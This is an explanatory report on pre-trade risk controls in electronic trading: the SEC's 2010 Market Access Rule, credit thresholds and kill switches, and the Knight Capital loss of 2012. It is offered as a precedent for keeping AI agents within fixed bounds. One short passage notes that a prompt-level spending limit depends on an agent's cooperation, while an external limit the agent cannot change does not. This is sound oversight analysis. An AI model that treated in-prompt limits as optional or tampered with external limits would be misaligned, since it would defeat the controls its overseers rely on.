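# Pre-trade risk controls for algorithmic trading as a precedent for bounded AI agents

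## How an automated order reaches a market and where it can be stopped

Pre-trade controls are automatic checks, each of which can reject an order to buy or sell a security or derivative before it reaches the market. Brokers and exchanges already ran many of these checks by choice when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule in 2010, which requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to have them. European regulators later adopted similar requirements. These rules impose mandated limits, meaning limits on automated software that a law or regulator requires a firm to have, regardless of who sets the limit's value.

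People who want AI agents kept within bounds have reason to ask whether limits of this kind hold. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with little human involvement. Well before such agents existed, trading software was acting on its own with real money, faster than anyone could follow. Lawmakers put limits on it more than a decade ago, so there is a record of what followed, including some expensive failures. The best known is Knight Capital's in August 2012. The two fields have also begun to overlap. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the EU's national market regulators. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes firms that use neural networks, reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often with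 no person in between.

In this report, an agent is "bounded" if limits fixed in advance cap what its actions can do, whatever the agent decides. A trading program that picks its own stocks but can never send an order above $1 million is bounded in order size, even if it picks stocks very badly.

### The path of one order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 200,000 shares of a stock trading at $50. The order's notional value, its quantity times its price, is $10 million.

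The order begins as a trading decision, made by a portfolio manager or by software that reads market data. (EU law treats trading as algorithmic if an algorithm sets even one parameter of the order, such as its timing or price. ESMA interprets this to include orders that a trader approves before they are sent.) At this point the fund can check its inputs. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, recommends that trading systems check incoming prices for stale data and odd jumps, and block orders based on suspect data while someone investigates. Nobody knows yet how far the purchase will move the price or how much of the order will be filled.

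The order then goes to the order management system, the fund's central record of its holdings and orders. A software vendor's guide, Quod Financial's *Pre-Trade Risk Controls in Electronic Trading*, places the checks on forbidden securities, concentration and buying power here, because this system has the positions and the compliance rules. The 200,000 shares are still a single order, so the total is easy to check, but it is not yet known how the order will be split or at what prices it will trade.

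An order to buy 200,000 shares, sent in one piece, would probably push the price up. An execution algorithm therefore takes this parent order and fills it through smaller child orders, for example 400 orders of 500 shares each. CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013), a consultation by the US derivatives regulator, describes algorithms that manage the size, frequency and timing of the child orders, often with some randomness. If a bug keeps the algorithm sending orders after the parent order is complete, a check on the size of each child order won't catch it, because each is still only 500 shares. At $50 a share, 2,000 extra child orders would come to a million shares, or $50 million. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply size limits to the parent and to each child, and to compare the running total of the children with the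 parent.

The child orders then reach the broker's gateway. Most investors need a broker because they lack market access, the ability to send orders directly to an exchange or other trading venue. The broker is a regulated firm and is answerable for the checks on these orders. It can compare each order with the fund's credit and with everything else the fund has sent through the same gateway, but it cannot see orders the fund sends through other brokers. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges and vendors. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), the bank's report on those interviews, reports that at times no single party in the chain had a complete picture of a firm's exposure, and that some firms could not add up their own. FIA still wrote in 2024 that an accurate picture of a firm's starting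 positions is hard to assemble in time when the firm trades through several channels.

Some fast trading firms do not route their orders through their broker's systems. The Chicago Fed's *Trading Infrastructure graphic* describes what a broker can do about such a customer. The broker can make the customer connect through a server that the broker controls, or set its own limits on the exchange's server if the exchange offers that. It can also let someone else set the limits, either checking remotely whether the customer has set them or relying on the exchange's.

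The exchange runs its own checks, which are the same for every participant, before an order reaches the matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, the text of a European rule in the British regulator's handbook, requires trading venues to block orders with outlying prices or unusually large value or volume. An exchange has the best view of current prices in its own market but a poor view of what the customer holds elsewhere or whether a purchase offsets another risk. One exchange told the Chicago Fed researchers that it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved the price sharply but could miss one that slowly built up a position.

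Once two orders match, clearing begins. The clearing house and its member brokers settle the trade, collect what each side owes and track exposures. They can see executed trades rather than orders that might not execute, but they can no longer reject the order. An exchange may still reprice or cancel a clearly erroneous trade under its own rules. FIA prefers repricing because the other party may have made further decisions based on the trade.

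### What each control does

The numbers below are invented for illustration, except where a source is named.

An order-size limit caps a single order. With a limit of 250,000 shares, the fund's order for 200,000 passes, and the same order with an extra zero fails. Firms usually need a cap on notional value as well, because an order for 10,000 shares at $5,000 each is well under the share limit but worth $50 million. Real errors have been much larger. *Controlling risk in a lightning-speed trading environment* (Clark, early 2010) describes a Bear Stearns trader who in 2002 entered a sale of $4 billion instead of $4 million; more than $600 million of stock changed hands before anyone caught it. At Morgan Stanley in 2007, a trader overlooked a built-in multiplier of 1,000 and turned a $10.8 million purchase into one of $10.8 billion. FIA recommends that a system refuse all orders in an instrument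 for which nobody has set a size limit.

A price collar rejects orders priced too far from a reference price. If the stock last traded at $50 and the collar is 5%, it rejects any bid above $52.50, including a bid of $505 that a trader meant to enter as $50.50. In a fast-moving or thinly traded market, the reference price can become outdated, causing the collar to reject sensible orders.

A credit or capital threshold is a pre-set limit on the total exposure that a customer (credit) or the firm itself (capital) may build up. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) gives the example of a customer with a $5 million limit. If that customer has already sent $4.7 million of orders, an order for 10,000 shares at $50 would bring the total to $5.2 million, and the broker must block it, even though nothing is wrong with the order itself.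 A broker that sends orders to several exchanges may split the limit, with $2 million at one and $3 million at another. It may also raise the limit after a customer reaches it, if it follows its supervisory procedures and records why.

A position limit is a ceiling on the holdings in an account, desk or security. If the limit is 100,000 shares and a trader holds 70,000 with open orders to buy 20,000 more, a new order for 15,000 fails because the trader would hold 105,000 if everything filled. The system must count the open orders, because without them it would compute 85,000 and let the new order through. FIA calls the intraday version a "speed bump" because a firm's true starting position is hard to know.

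A message throttle stops or slows a system that sends too many orders in a given time. With a throttle of 100 messages a second, an algorithm that suddenly sends 5,000 in one second gets only 100 through. Clark describes a 2007 case in which a Credit Suisse trader, who was also a programmer, changed an algorithm's settings and set off a loop that sent 600,000 messages in 20 minutes, about 500 a second. The New York Stock Exchange rejected about 400,000 of them, but its message traffic still slowed severely. FIA insists that a throttle should never reject a cancellation, since that would leave a firm stuck with orders it is trying to withdraw. A related control counts how often a strategy has traded and re-entered the market without human intervention. When the count reaches a set limit, the control switches the strategy off until an authorised person turns it back on.

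A duplicate-order check limits how many times an account can send the same order in a short period. If the limit is three per second and an account sends the same order for 500 shares at $50.00 five times within a second, the fourth and fifth fail the check. The limit is hard to choose because an execution algorithm that splits a parent order evenly sends identical child orders on purpose.

A kill switch cancels a system's or a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. If a malfunctioning program has 3,000 orders open and has already bought 40,000 shares, the switch cancels those orders and blocks any more, but the shares stay in the account and someone has to decide what to do with them. FIA regards the kill switch as a last resort that rests on human judgement, and says it may be redundant where trader, broker and exchange all have adequate pre-trade controls. That is a demanding condition,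 given that two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms and every exchange in the Chicago Fed interviews had experienced at least one errant algorithm.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

Whether these checks are binding depends on who can override them. A hard block stops an order and cannot be overridden by the individual trader, while a soft block raises a warning that the trader can override. Both can apply to the same measure. For example, a soft block at 150,000 shares would require the trader to confirm the order, and a hard block at 250,000 would stop it.

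ESMA's non-binding briefing treats hard blocks as compulsory under the EU rules and soft blocks as strongly recommended. A block that the trading desk can lift is not a hard block, even if a third party consents. The trader also may not get around a hard block by splitting the rejected order into smaller ones. Before a limit is changed, its parameters must be reviewed with the risk and compliance departments involved. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring the trader to take a deliberate step to proceed, such as retyping the order details, presumably because people click through warnings.

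The remaining issue is calibration, which means choosing the number at which a limit takes effect and reviewing it later. Under both the American and the European rules, the firm chooses the number and has a duty to justify it. A hard block set at ten times the largest order the firm would ever send still formally counts as a hard block, but it offers little protection.

### Before the order or after the trade

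Monitoring after the trade works well when problems develop slowly, but software that sends 1,000 orders a second will send 30,000 while a person looks at an alarm for half a minute. Clark cites a former SEC official who estimated that hundreds of thousands of trades worth billions of dollars could take place during a two-minute delay in reporting to the broker. She also repeats a story that the head of the Eurex exchange told at an industry panel, in which a US trading firm went bust in 16 seconds in 2003 after an employee who was not supposed to use algorithms switched one on, and the firm took 47 minutes to notice. The story is second-hand and the firm is unnamed, so it deserves some caution.

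SEC staff have said that a broker must reject an offending order before it enters the market, because an order that has entered might execute. Some brokers had wondered whether they could instead send the order to the exchange and cancel it at once, or scramble it so that the exchange could not process it, but the staff rejected both options.

Each pre-trade check delays an order, and fast traders compete on speed. In 2013 the CFTC worried about a race to the bottom, in which brokers win customers by checking less, and noted an industry proposal to put some controls at the exchange, where everyone would face the same delay. The worry had some basis. Clark describes how the futures broker MF Global removed trading limits to gain speed and then lost $141.5 million to a rogue trader in February 2008.

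A check that must finish in a tiny fraction of a second can also use only a little information. For this reason, FIA argues that brokers should apply credit controls after the trade, when they can take account of collateral and of positions opened elsewhere, and that pre-trade controls should concentrate on preventing errors. The SEC rule nevertheless requires brokers to apply credit thresholds before an order goes out. This is workable because brokers need only subtract securities orders from the threshold as they go to exchanges and similar venues, although they should consider the customer's business in all markets when they set it. The pre-trade figure therefore only roughly approximates the customer's true exposure, and firms need the slower, fuller calculation too.

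### Limits inside the software and limits outside it

A firm can write a limit into the trading algorithm itself. ESMA encourages this where possible, since an algorithm that cannot generate an oversized order does not need to be stopped from sending one. But a fault in the algorithm may also disable the limit. One firm told the Chicago Fed researchers about two runaway algorithms, the second caused by a bug introduced while fixing the cause of the first.

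The alternative is a separate system that receives the finished order and tests it regardless of how the algorithm produced it. American and European regulators both require this separation between customer and broker. The SEC requires a broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of its financial controls, and a customer's own checks do not excuse the broker from running its own. SEC staff allow a broker to install its controls on the customer's premises, but warn that it would then have to monitor rigorously whether it still had exclusive control of them.

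An instruction in an AI agent's prompt not to spend more than $500 is a limit inside the software, while a payment service that declines any larger charge is a limit outside it, provided the agent cannot change the service's settings. Only the outside limit fully bounds the agent, because it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. But a separate system can test only what it can read from the request or count for itself, such as size, price, rate and running totals, so it will let through a foolish order that passes those tests.

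## The SEC Market Access Rule of 2010

Until 2011, a US broker could let a customer trade on an exchange without any separate system checking the customer's orders. Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, and each member trades under an identifier assigned by the exchange. A hedge fund that is not a member uses its broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for all trading under it.

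The SEC (2010) described two forms of this arrangement when it proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010. With "direct market access", the customer's orders pass through the broker's systems on the way to the exchange. With "sponsored access", they bypass those systems, though an outside technology company may run some checks for the broker. In some cases, known as "unfiltered" or "naked" access, nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The broker could not stop orders sent in its name and might not know what its customer was doing. Some brokers simply took the customer's word that it had its own controls.

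### Why brokers left the checks out

Customers wanted sponsored access for several reasons. It kept their strategies confidential, and it could save on fees, because exchanges charge high-volume members less and several small firms trading under one identifier could reach a cheaper tier. A broker could provide both benefits while keeping its checks. Customers also wanted speed, which did require dropping the checks, because a strategy that depends on reaching a quote first will lose to a rival whose orders skip them.

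As a hypothetical example, suppose a fast trading firm pays a broker $1 million a year in commissions and will move to any competitor that skips pre-trade checks. Without the checks, there is a 1% chance each year of a runaway algorithm that costs the broker $50 million. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, less than the commissions, so a broker that looks only at its own accounts drops the checks and keeps the customer. This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else in the market. Some brokers refused to offer such unchecked, or "naked", access because of the danger, but the SEC (2010), in the November release adopting the rule, thought that competition could force them to offer it if nothing changed.

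Naked access was clearly widespread, but nobody had a reliable figure for it, and the evidence fits anything from a tenth of the market to more than a third. The SEC proposal cited an estimate of 38% of daily volume in US shares, which came from a report by the research firm Aite Group that the Wall Street Journal had covered. Aite put sponsored access as a whole, with or without checks, at 50%, while a Nasdaq executive had spoken of more than 15% of his own exchange's volume. Lime Brokerage gave a range of 10% to 38% for naked access and thought the practice's share of orders placed, as opposed to trades completed, was probably much higher. The SEC had asked the public for a percentage in January, but it had no better figure by November and used 38% again in that month's release.

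To show what could go wrong, the SEC imagined an algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth $6,000 and looks ordinary. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Real errors also supported the case for the rule. In September 2008, a burst of mistaken orders from one firm sent Google's shares down by as much as 93%, and Nasdaq had to cancel trades and correct the closing price. Southwest Securities reported a $6.3 million quarterly loss in 2009 after a smaller broker that traded through it went far beyond its credit limits. The exchange had sent Southwest alerts during the day, but the trading continued until the close. In Tokyo in 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares at one yen, and the exchange's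 rules did not allow anyone to cancel the trade.

These errors are better evidence for checking every order than for banning naked access alone, because the SEC did not tie any of them to naked access and the Mizuho order was a typing mistake by a broker's own trader. The SEC also read them this way, and wrote a rule that covers a broker's own trading as well as its customers'. On 6 May 2010, four months after the proposal, US markets fell more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered. The SEC later cited this as an example of how fast a shock could spread.

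Existing rules did not close the gap. The New York Stock Exchange and the brokers' self-regulatory body, now called FINRA, had issued mostly advisory guidance. Exchanges let customers trade under a member's identifier if the member accepted responsibility and the parties signed certain contracts. The SEC approved a stricter Nasdaq rule in January 2010, but it applied only on Nasdaq, which delayed it until 360 days after approval. The SEC wanted a single standard for all exchanges so that nobody could avoid it by trading elsewhere.

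### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC received 47 comment letters, adopted the rule on 3 November 2010 and gave brokers until 14 July 2011 to comply. The rule makes the broker a gatekeeper, meaning a regulated firm that orders must pass through and that is responsible for the checks on them.

Paragraph (a) defines which brokers the rule covers. A broker has market access if it can trade on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders) because it is a member or subscriber there. The SEC estimated that 1,295 of about 5,178 registered brokers had such access. Some private venues also admit subscribers who are not brokers, and the January draft did not cover their orders. After commenters urged the SEC to include these orders, it made the broker that operates the venue responsible for checking them. This added about 80 brokers, for a total of 1,375. In 2014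 SEC staff confirmed that the rule also covers the quotes of market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. The rule does not cover futures contracts.

Under the general duty in paragraph (b), a broker must "establish, document, and maintain" controls and supervisory procedures that are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. It must also keep a written description of the controls. Brokers that only reroute an exchange's orders to better prices elsewhere are exempt from most of the rule because another broker has just checked those orders. They must still screen the orders for errors.

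**Credit and capital thresholds.** Paragraph (c)(1)(i) requires a broker to set, in advance, an aggregate credit or capital threshold for each customer and for its own trading, and to have controls that reject any order that would exceed one. Where appropriate, the broker must also set narrower limits, for example by sector or by security. The SEC suggested, but did not require, early warnings as a customer approaches its threshold.

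**Erroneous and duplicate orders.** Paragraph (c)(1)(ii) requires controls that reject apparent duplicates and orders outside appropriate price or size limits, judged individually or "over a short period of time". The short-period test matters for runaway software. In the SEC's hypothetical malfunction, each $6,000 order would pass a size limit on its own, so only a check that adds orders up or recognises repeats would stop them.

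Price and size also need separate tests. In an example from the SEC, a trader means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders have a notional value of $4,000, so a cap on notional value would not catch the error. Mizuho's order was likewise worth 610,000 yen both as intended and as entered. A price collar would have caught both errors.

**Regulatory checks.** Under paragraph (c)(2), the broker must block orders that break any rule that can only be met before order entry. These rules include trading halts, exchange rules on special order types, and the requirement to locate shares before selling them short. The broker must also block orders in securities that it or the customer may not trade, and let only people and accounts it has approved use its trading systems. Its surveillance staff must receive reports of executed trades immediately. The SEC stressed that none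 of this created new trading rules. Brokers can still check for fraud and manipulation later, because detecting them often depends on seeing a pattern across multiple orders.

### Who controls the controls

Paragraph (d) puts all these checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Brokers had been relying on customers or outside companies to run the checks, and the SEC objected that customers who ran them would in effect be policing themselves. Only the broker's staff may decide to change a limit, and they must be able to monitor the controls in real time.

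The broker may buy the software from a vendor, another broker or an exchange, and the system may sit on the supplier's premises. The supplier can change a setting as the broker's agent, but only on a specific instruction each time. The supplier must be independent of the customer. The SEC said it would look at the substance of their relationship, so a supplier that the customer does not own could still fail the test if it depended on the customer for business. According to SEC staff, the broker cannot rely on the supplier's assurances, even when the supplier is an exchange. It must investigate for itself, for instance by checking who owns the supplier and who its main clients are.

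Brokers often trade through other brokers, and the one with market access may see only a single pooled account with hundreds of unknown investors behind it, so it cannot tell whether one of them is trading with himself to fake activity. After many commenters pointed this out, the SEC made one exception, which lets the broker assign particular regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the investors better. This requires a written contract and a thorough investigation beforehand, and the broker with market access remains responsible if the other one fails. The exception does not cover credit thresholds or error checks. SEC staff added in 2014 that it does not apply when the customer is trading for its own account. Allowing it there would bring back the self-policing that the rule was meant to end.

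Customers may add stricter limits of their own. The brokerage group ConvergEx had pointed out that sophisticated customers often tighten limits for particular traders, and the SEC did not object as long as the broker's limits also stayed in place.

Paragraph (e) requires the broker to have a system for regularly reviewing whether its controls work and for fixing problems promptly. At least once a year, the broker must also review its market access business under written procedures. The chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The broker keeps the certificate in its own records, where examiners can ask for it.

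Several commenters wanted a risk or compliance officer to sign the certificate instead of the chief executive. Lek Securities, a broker, argued that a chief executive is unlikely to understand computerised controls and would have to hire a consultant. The SEC kept the requirement. It expected specialists to do most of the work and the chief executive to spend about five hours a year on it. It also hoped that requiring the signature would get a firm's business and compliance staff to talk to each other. The certificate gives a senior person a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence that the controls work, because five hours is not enough to test a trading system.

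### The credit check worked through

Suppose a customer has a threshold of $10 million. Today it has bought $6 million of shares and has unexecuted orders to buy another $3 million. It now sends an order to buy $1.5 million more.

If the broker counts open orders, the total is $6 million + $3 million + $1.5 million = $10.5 million, and its system rejects the new order. If the broker counts only executed trades, the total is $6 million + $1.5 million = $7.5 million, and the order passes. If all the orders then fill, the customer will have bought $10.5 million of shares, and the broker carries the immediate financial risk of the full amount, including the $500,000 over the limit.

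Goldman Sachs had asked the SEC for something close to the second method, in which a broker would block new orders and cancel open ones only after executed trades had passed the limit. The SEC refused, because a fast system can build up exposure before anyone has counted it. In the SEC's hypothetical malfunction, an algorithm sends 1,000 orders of $6,000 each, or $6 million in total, every second. If reports of executed trades take half a second to come back, the algorithm will have entered another $3 million of orders by the time the broker learns that the customer has reached its limit, which can also be executed.

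However, a broker that counted every open order in full would block customers who were far below their limits, because some strategies place many orders and cancel most of them. The SEC therefore let brokers discount open orders according to how likely they are to execute, provided that a reasonable risk model supports the discount.

This concession can reverse the result of the example. If the model predicts that half of the customer's open orders will fill, the $3 million counts as $1.5 million and the total falls to $9 million, so the new order passes even with its full value counted. It passes whenever the model predicts that no more than five-sixths of the open orders will fill, since five-sixths of $3 million is $2.5 million, which brings the total to exactly $10 million.

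The discount can be very large for a customer who cancels nearly every order. If only one order in ten normally executes, the $4 million left under the $10 million threshold leaves room for $40 million of open orders. If all of those filled, the customer would have bought $46 million of shares. The limit can therefore depend heavily on a forecast based on ordinary days, which is least reliable when the algorithm has a fault or the market suddenly moves through the prices at which its orders are waiting. The SEC told brokers to monitor and correct their models, but a correction made after the orders have filled comes too late for that day.

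A broker that splits a customer's limit between exchanges must assume, at each exchange, that the customer has used its full allowance on all the others. In the SEC's example, a $1 million limit is split into $200,000 for each of five exchanges, and the broker may not move an unused part from one exchange to another. This is safe but clumsy, because a customer who trades on only one exchange is blocked at a fifth of its real limit.

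### "Reasonably designed"

The broker chose the $10 million figure in the example; the rule sets no dollar amounts. It also doesn't specify how far a price may differ from the market price, how many identical orders count as duplicates, or how long a "short period of time" lasts. In January the SEC had asked whether it should list the factors that determine a threshold and give more guidance on the short period, but it adopted the wording without doing either.

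The SEC did not set a fixed figure because brokers differ too much for one number to suit them all. Sending the same order many times in a second is probably a mistake at a broker for small investors, but it may be normal for a high-frequency trading firm, so the SEC expected the check for duplicate orders to be more tolerant for such firms. A fixed figure would also have become outdated as trading got faster.

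As worded, the standard applies to the design of the controls rather than the outcome of each order. A bad order that gets through does not by itself prove a violation, and a broker with poor controls is in breach even if nothing goes wrong. Most commenters who discussed the standard supported it. Deutsche Bank was concerned about the duty to set narrower limits "where appropriate", fearing that a regulator might later find a violation because the bank had not set them finely enough. The SEC replied that the wording was meant to give brokers flexibility, and that each should assess its own business and customers. That doesn't really answer the bank's concern, because a broker can make the assessment in good faith and still learn only from an examiner that it was wrong.

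SEC staff explained most fully how to choose a threshold in their 2014 answers. They called the choice a matter of "reasonable business judgment", but said a broker should be able to show why it picked the figure, how the figure meaningfully limits its exposure, and how it checks that the figure is still right. The broker should consider the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and write down its decision. In the example, the broker's file might show that the customer usually buys $5 million to $7 million of shares a day and can pay for $10 million. If the customer's trading then fell to $1 million a day, the broker would have to ask whether $10 million still made sense.

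The word "meaningfully" matters most here, because a broker would struggle to explain a threshold of $10 billion for this customer. However, these answers are staff views, not Commission rules, and the rule does not require brokers to submit their thresholds for approval. A regulator will normally see a bad threshold only in an examination or after a loss. The first enforcement case, for example, followed Knight Capital's trading loss of August 2012.

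### Objections on cost, delay and flexibility

Nearly all the commenters supported the rule's aim, and their objections concerned its cost and details. The SEC estimated that the average broker would spend about $83,000 to comply initially and about $82,000 a year afterwards, or $114.4 million and $112.9 million for all 1,375 brokers. The clearing firm Pershing estimated $500,000 to $1 million a year for the technology alone. Wedbush Securities, another broker, estimated more than $2 million a year, and Lek Securities expected compliance to cost 10 to 20 times the SEC's estimate.

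The SEC answered that its figures were averages. It assumed that 95% of brokers already had most of the controls and needed about two weeks of upgrades, while 5% would have to build a system from scratch over three months. It agreed that some brokers would face costs like those in the letters, but expected that far more would not. The SEC based the 95/5 split on conversations with the industry rather than a survey. The split is consistent with naked access being 38% of trading only if a few brokers handled most of that business. This is plausible, but the SEC did not demonstrate it. Its estimate for building a system from scratch also comes to only about $270,000, well below what any of the brokers in the letters expected to pay. The official total may therefore be too low, though the commenters had an interest in high numbers and the SEC received no independent estimates.

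Delay was the more fundamental objection. A committee of the American Bar Association warned that some small trading firms could not survive if their orders had to pass through a broker's checks, because their algorithms would be too slow to work. The trading firm Jane Street argued that small brokers used sponsored access to compete with larger ones that could afford their own fast connections. It said that if the small brokers left, fewer firms would offer to buy and sell, and investors would pay more to trade.

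The SEC conceded nearly all of this. It accepted that the rule would probably slow orders, reduce liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) and raise trading costs, and that some small brokers might merge or leave. It judged that ending unfiltered access justified these effects. But it did not estimate them in dollars, since the $114.4 million covers only technology and compliance work, or estimate how much the rule would save by preventing accidents. Readers therefore cannot use the release to check the SEC's judgement that rare disasters mattered more than a small, steady burden.

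The SEC gave brokers some flexibility, with the discount for open orders and the exception for brokers who know the investors better, but it made no concession on who should be responsible for the checks. Several large brokers wanted exchanges to run some of them, such as those for price errors and trading halts, because an exchange can treat every order alike. The SEC replied that brokers could use an exchange's tools if they controlled the settings, and that exchanges could add their own checks, but that the duty belonged to the broker in the first instance. SEC staff later warned that a broker using separate tools at several exchanges must coordinate them, because no single tool measures the customer's total across all of them.

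Other commenters feared that every broker in a chain would have to repeat the same checks. The SEC replied that only the broker with market access has the duty, so the rule does not require multiple layers of checks on any order. This kept the delay down, but it also means the rule requires no backup if that broker's controls fail.

### What a duty on every broker changed

Before the rule, if the broker in the invented example kept its checks, the $1 million customer who threatened to leave could move to a less careful broker. Once every broker with market access has to run the checks, the customer can't avoid them by switching, so the careful broker doesn't lose business by keeping them. Wedbush had made this argument to the SEC, saying that if certain filters apply to all orders, sponsored or not, the speed advantage of going without them disappears. When small brokers complained of losing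 their fast access, the SEC similarly replied that large brokers could no longer offer it either.

The rule also covers brokers' own trading, for the same reason. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, worried that a broker's own traders could gain a speed advantage over its customers if only the customers' orders had to wait for risk checks. It wanted brokers to be able to use risk technology developed by their customers. The SEC did not allow that, but the broker's own orders must also be checked, so its traders cannot skip the checks.

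Brokers may no longer compete by leaving the checks out, but they can still compete to run them faster, which is harmless if the faster check is as good. They can also compete on where they set the limits, because the rule requires every broker to have checks but leaves each broker to decide how strict they are. Brokers have a reason to be lenient, since they earn more when their customers trade more. A customer who dislikes a $10 million threshold can look for a broker who will allow $30 million, and the only obstacle is the second broker's duty to justify the figure.

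The rule has another kind of gap when the customer and the broker are the same firm. The Bar Association committee expected some algorithmic trading firms to register as brokers to avoid the delay of sending orders through another broker's system. Such a firm must still run every check in the rule and set a capital threshold for its own trading. But the SEC had insisted on exclusive broker control so that customers would not police themselves, and a firm that trades for itself under its own identifier is policing itself.

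## Knight Capital's trading loss of August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker whose software sent orders directly to the exchanges, without going through another broker. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its order routers malfunctioned and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. At the time, Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Market Access Rule had applied to the firm for over a year, and the requirements that the SEC had postponed had been in force since 30 November 2011.

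Most of the public detail comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a blog post by a web operations engineer, warns against reading the order as an accident investigation. The order lists broken rules but leaves out what Knight's engineers were trying to do and what they got right. Aviation has an independent body to investigate accidents, while electronic trading has only the SEC. The order is therefore poor evidence of why people at Knight acted as they did, but much better evidence of which machine sent which trading orders and what controls the firm had.

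### The unused code

The router, known as SMARS, received parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues. It contained a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on the servers, where an order with the right setting could still start it.

Power Peg originally had a counter that added up the shares as child orders filled, and it stopped sending orders once the total reached the size of the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, but did not retest Power Peg afterwards. Without the counter, Power Peg could not tell when the parent order had been filled. If a customer wanted 300 shares and Power Peg bought them 100 at a time, it would send a fourth order after the first three had filled, and continue until someone switched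 it off.

The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing started Power Peg. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a programme for small investors' orders, the Retail Liquidity Program, to begin on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. It intended this code to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A "yes" would now mean "use the new programme" instead of "use Power Peg", but only on a server that had the new code.

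Knight installed the code in stages, starting on 27 July. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. No second technician checked the work. The SMARS group had no written procedures for installing code, although other groups at Knight did.

### The morning of 1 August

The first signs of the problem came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. At about 8:01, SMARS began processing customer orders that were eligible for the new programme and marked for pre-market trading. As it did so, an internal system sent e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these e-mails before the open, but nobody acted on them.

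*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which uses Knight as a case study, describes these e-mails as alerts that staff left untreated. This is a little unfair because, according to the SEC, Knight had not designed them as alerts and its staff did not generally read such messages. The SEC did point out that the e-mails offered a chance to catch the fault, but their importance is far more obvious in hindsight than it can have been at eight that morning.

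When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth received orders with the flag set to "yes", started Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this information to the router.

Power Peg processed 212 small parent orders from retail investors. SMARS turned these into millions of child orders and obtained over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is an average of nearly 19,000 executions per parent order and about 100 shares per execution. A size limit on individual child orders would not have helped, because each was an ordinary small order.

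Senior staff at Knight quickly noticed a large volume of positions building up at the open. Officials on the New York Stock Exchange's trading floor also spotted the unusual trades and warned the firm, according to *Knight Capital Group Did Accidentally Evil Computer Knock Down Trading House*, a business school commentary on the case from INSEAD Knowledge. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and its technology staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading.

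In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, presumably because its engineers suspected the most recent change. Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on these servers as well.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends four controls in response to the Knight accident: checking the installation on every server, removing dead code, handling alerts with more discipline, and automated rollback, which returns the software to its previous version. The first two would probably have prevented the accident. Automated rollback during trading would have repeated the engineers' mistake faster, unless it had also cleared the flag from incoming orders, whereas disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause.

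### What it cost

Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was also short about $3.15 billion in another 74 stocks, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. The New York Times (2012) reported the firm's first estimate of the loss, $440 million, or about $10 million a minute. This exceeded Knight's revenue of $289 million in the previous quarter. Knight later put the total at $461.1 million, made up of a $457.6 million trading loss and related costs, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*.

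The firm came close to bankruptcy. A group of investors rescued it with $400 million on 6 August, and existing shareholders lost 70% of their equity, according to *Schapiro*, a trade-press report in Financial Planning. Customers also left. *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012) reported that volume on Knight Match, a trading system popular with high-frequency traders, fell by 44% in August. In July 2013 Knight's parent company combined with GETCO, another trading firm, and ceased to exist under its old name.

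Other traders gained or lost depending on which side of the orders they were on. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. Shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012), a news report.

### Why the limits did not stop it

Knight had pre-trade controls that checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally. All of these checks came before SMARS, the router, so they tested the 212 parent orders, which had no errors. The error arose inside the router, and Knight had no adequate check between the router and the market.

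One control the SEC said Knight lacked was a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. For the hypothetical customer who wants 300 shares, such a control would add up the shares in child orders that have filled or are still open and reject any new child order that would take the total past 300, so it would have blocked the fourth. It would also have been easy to calibrate, because the customer's order sets the limit.

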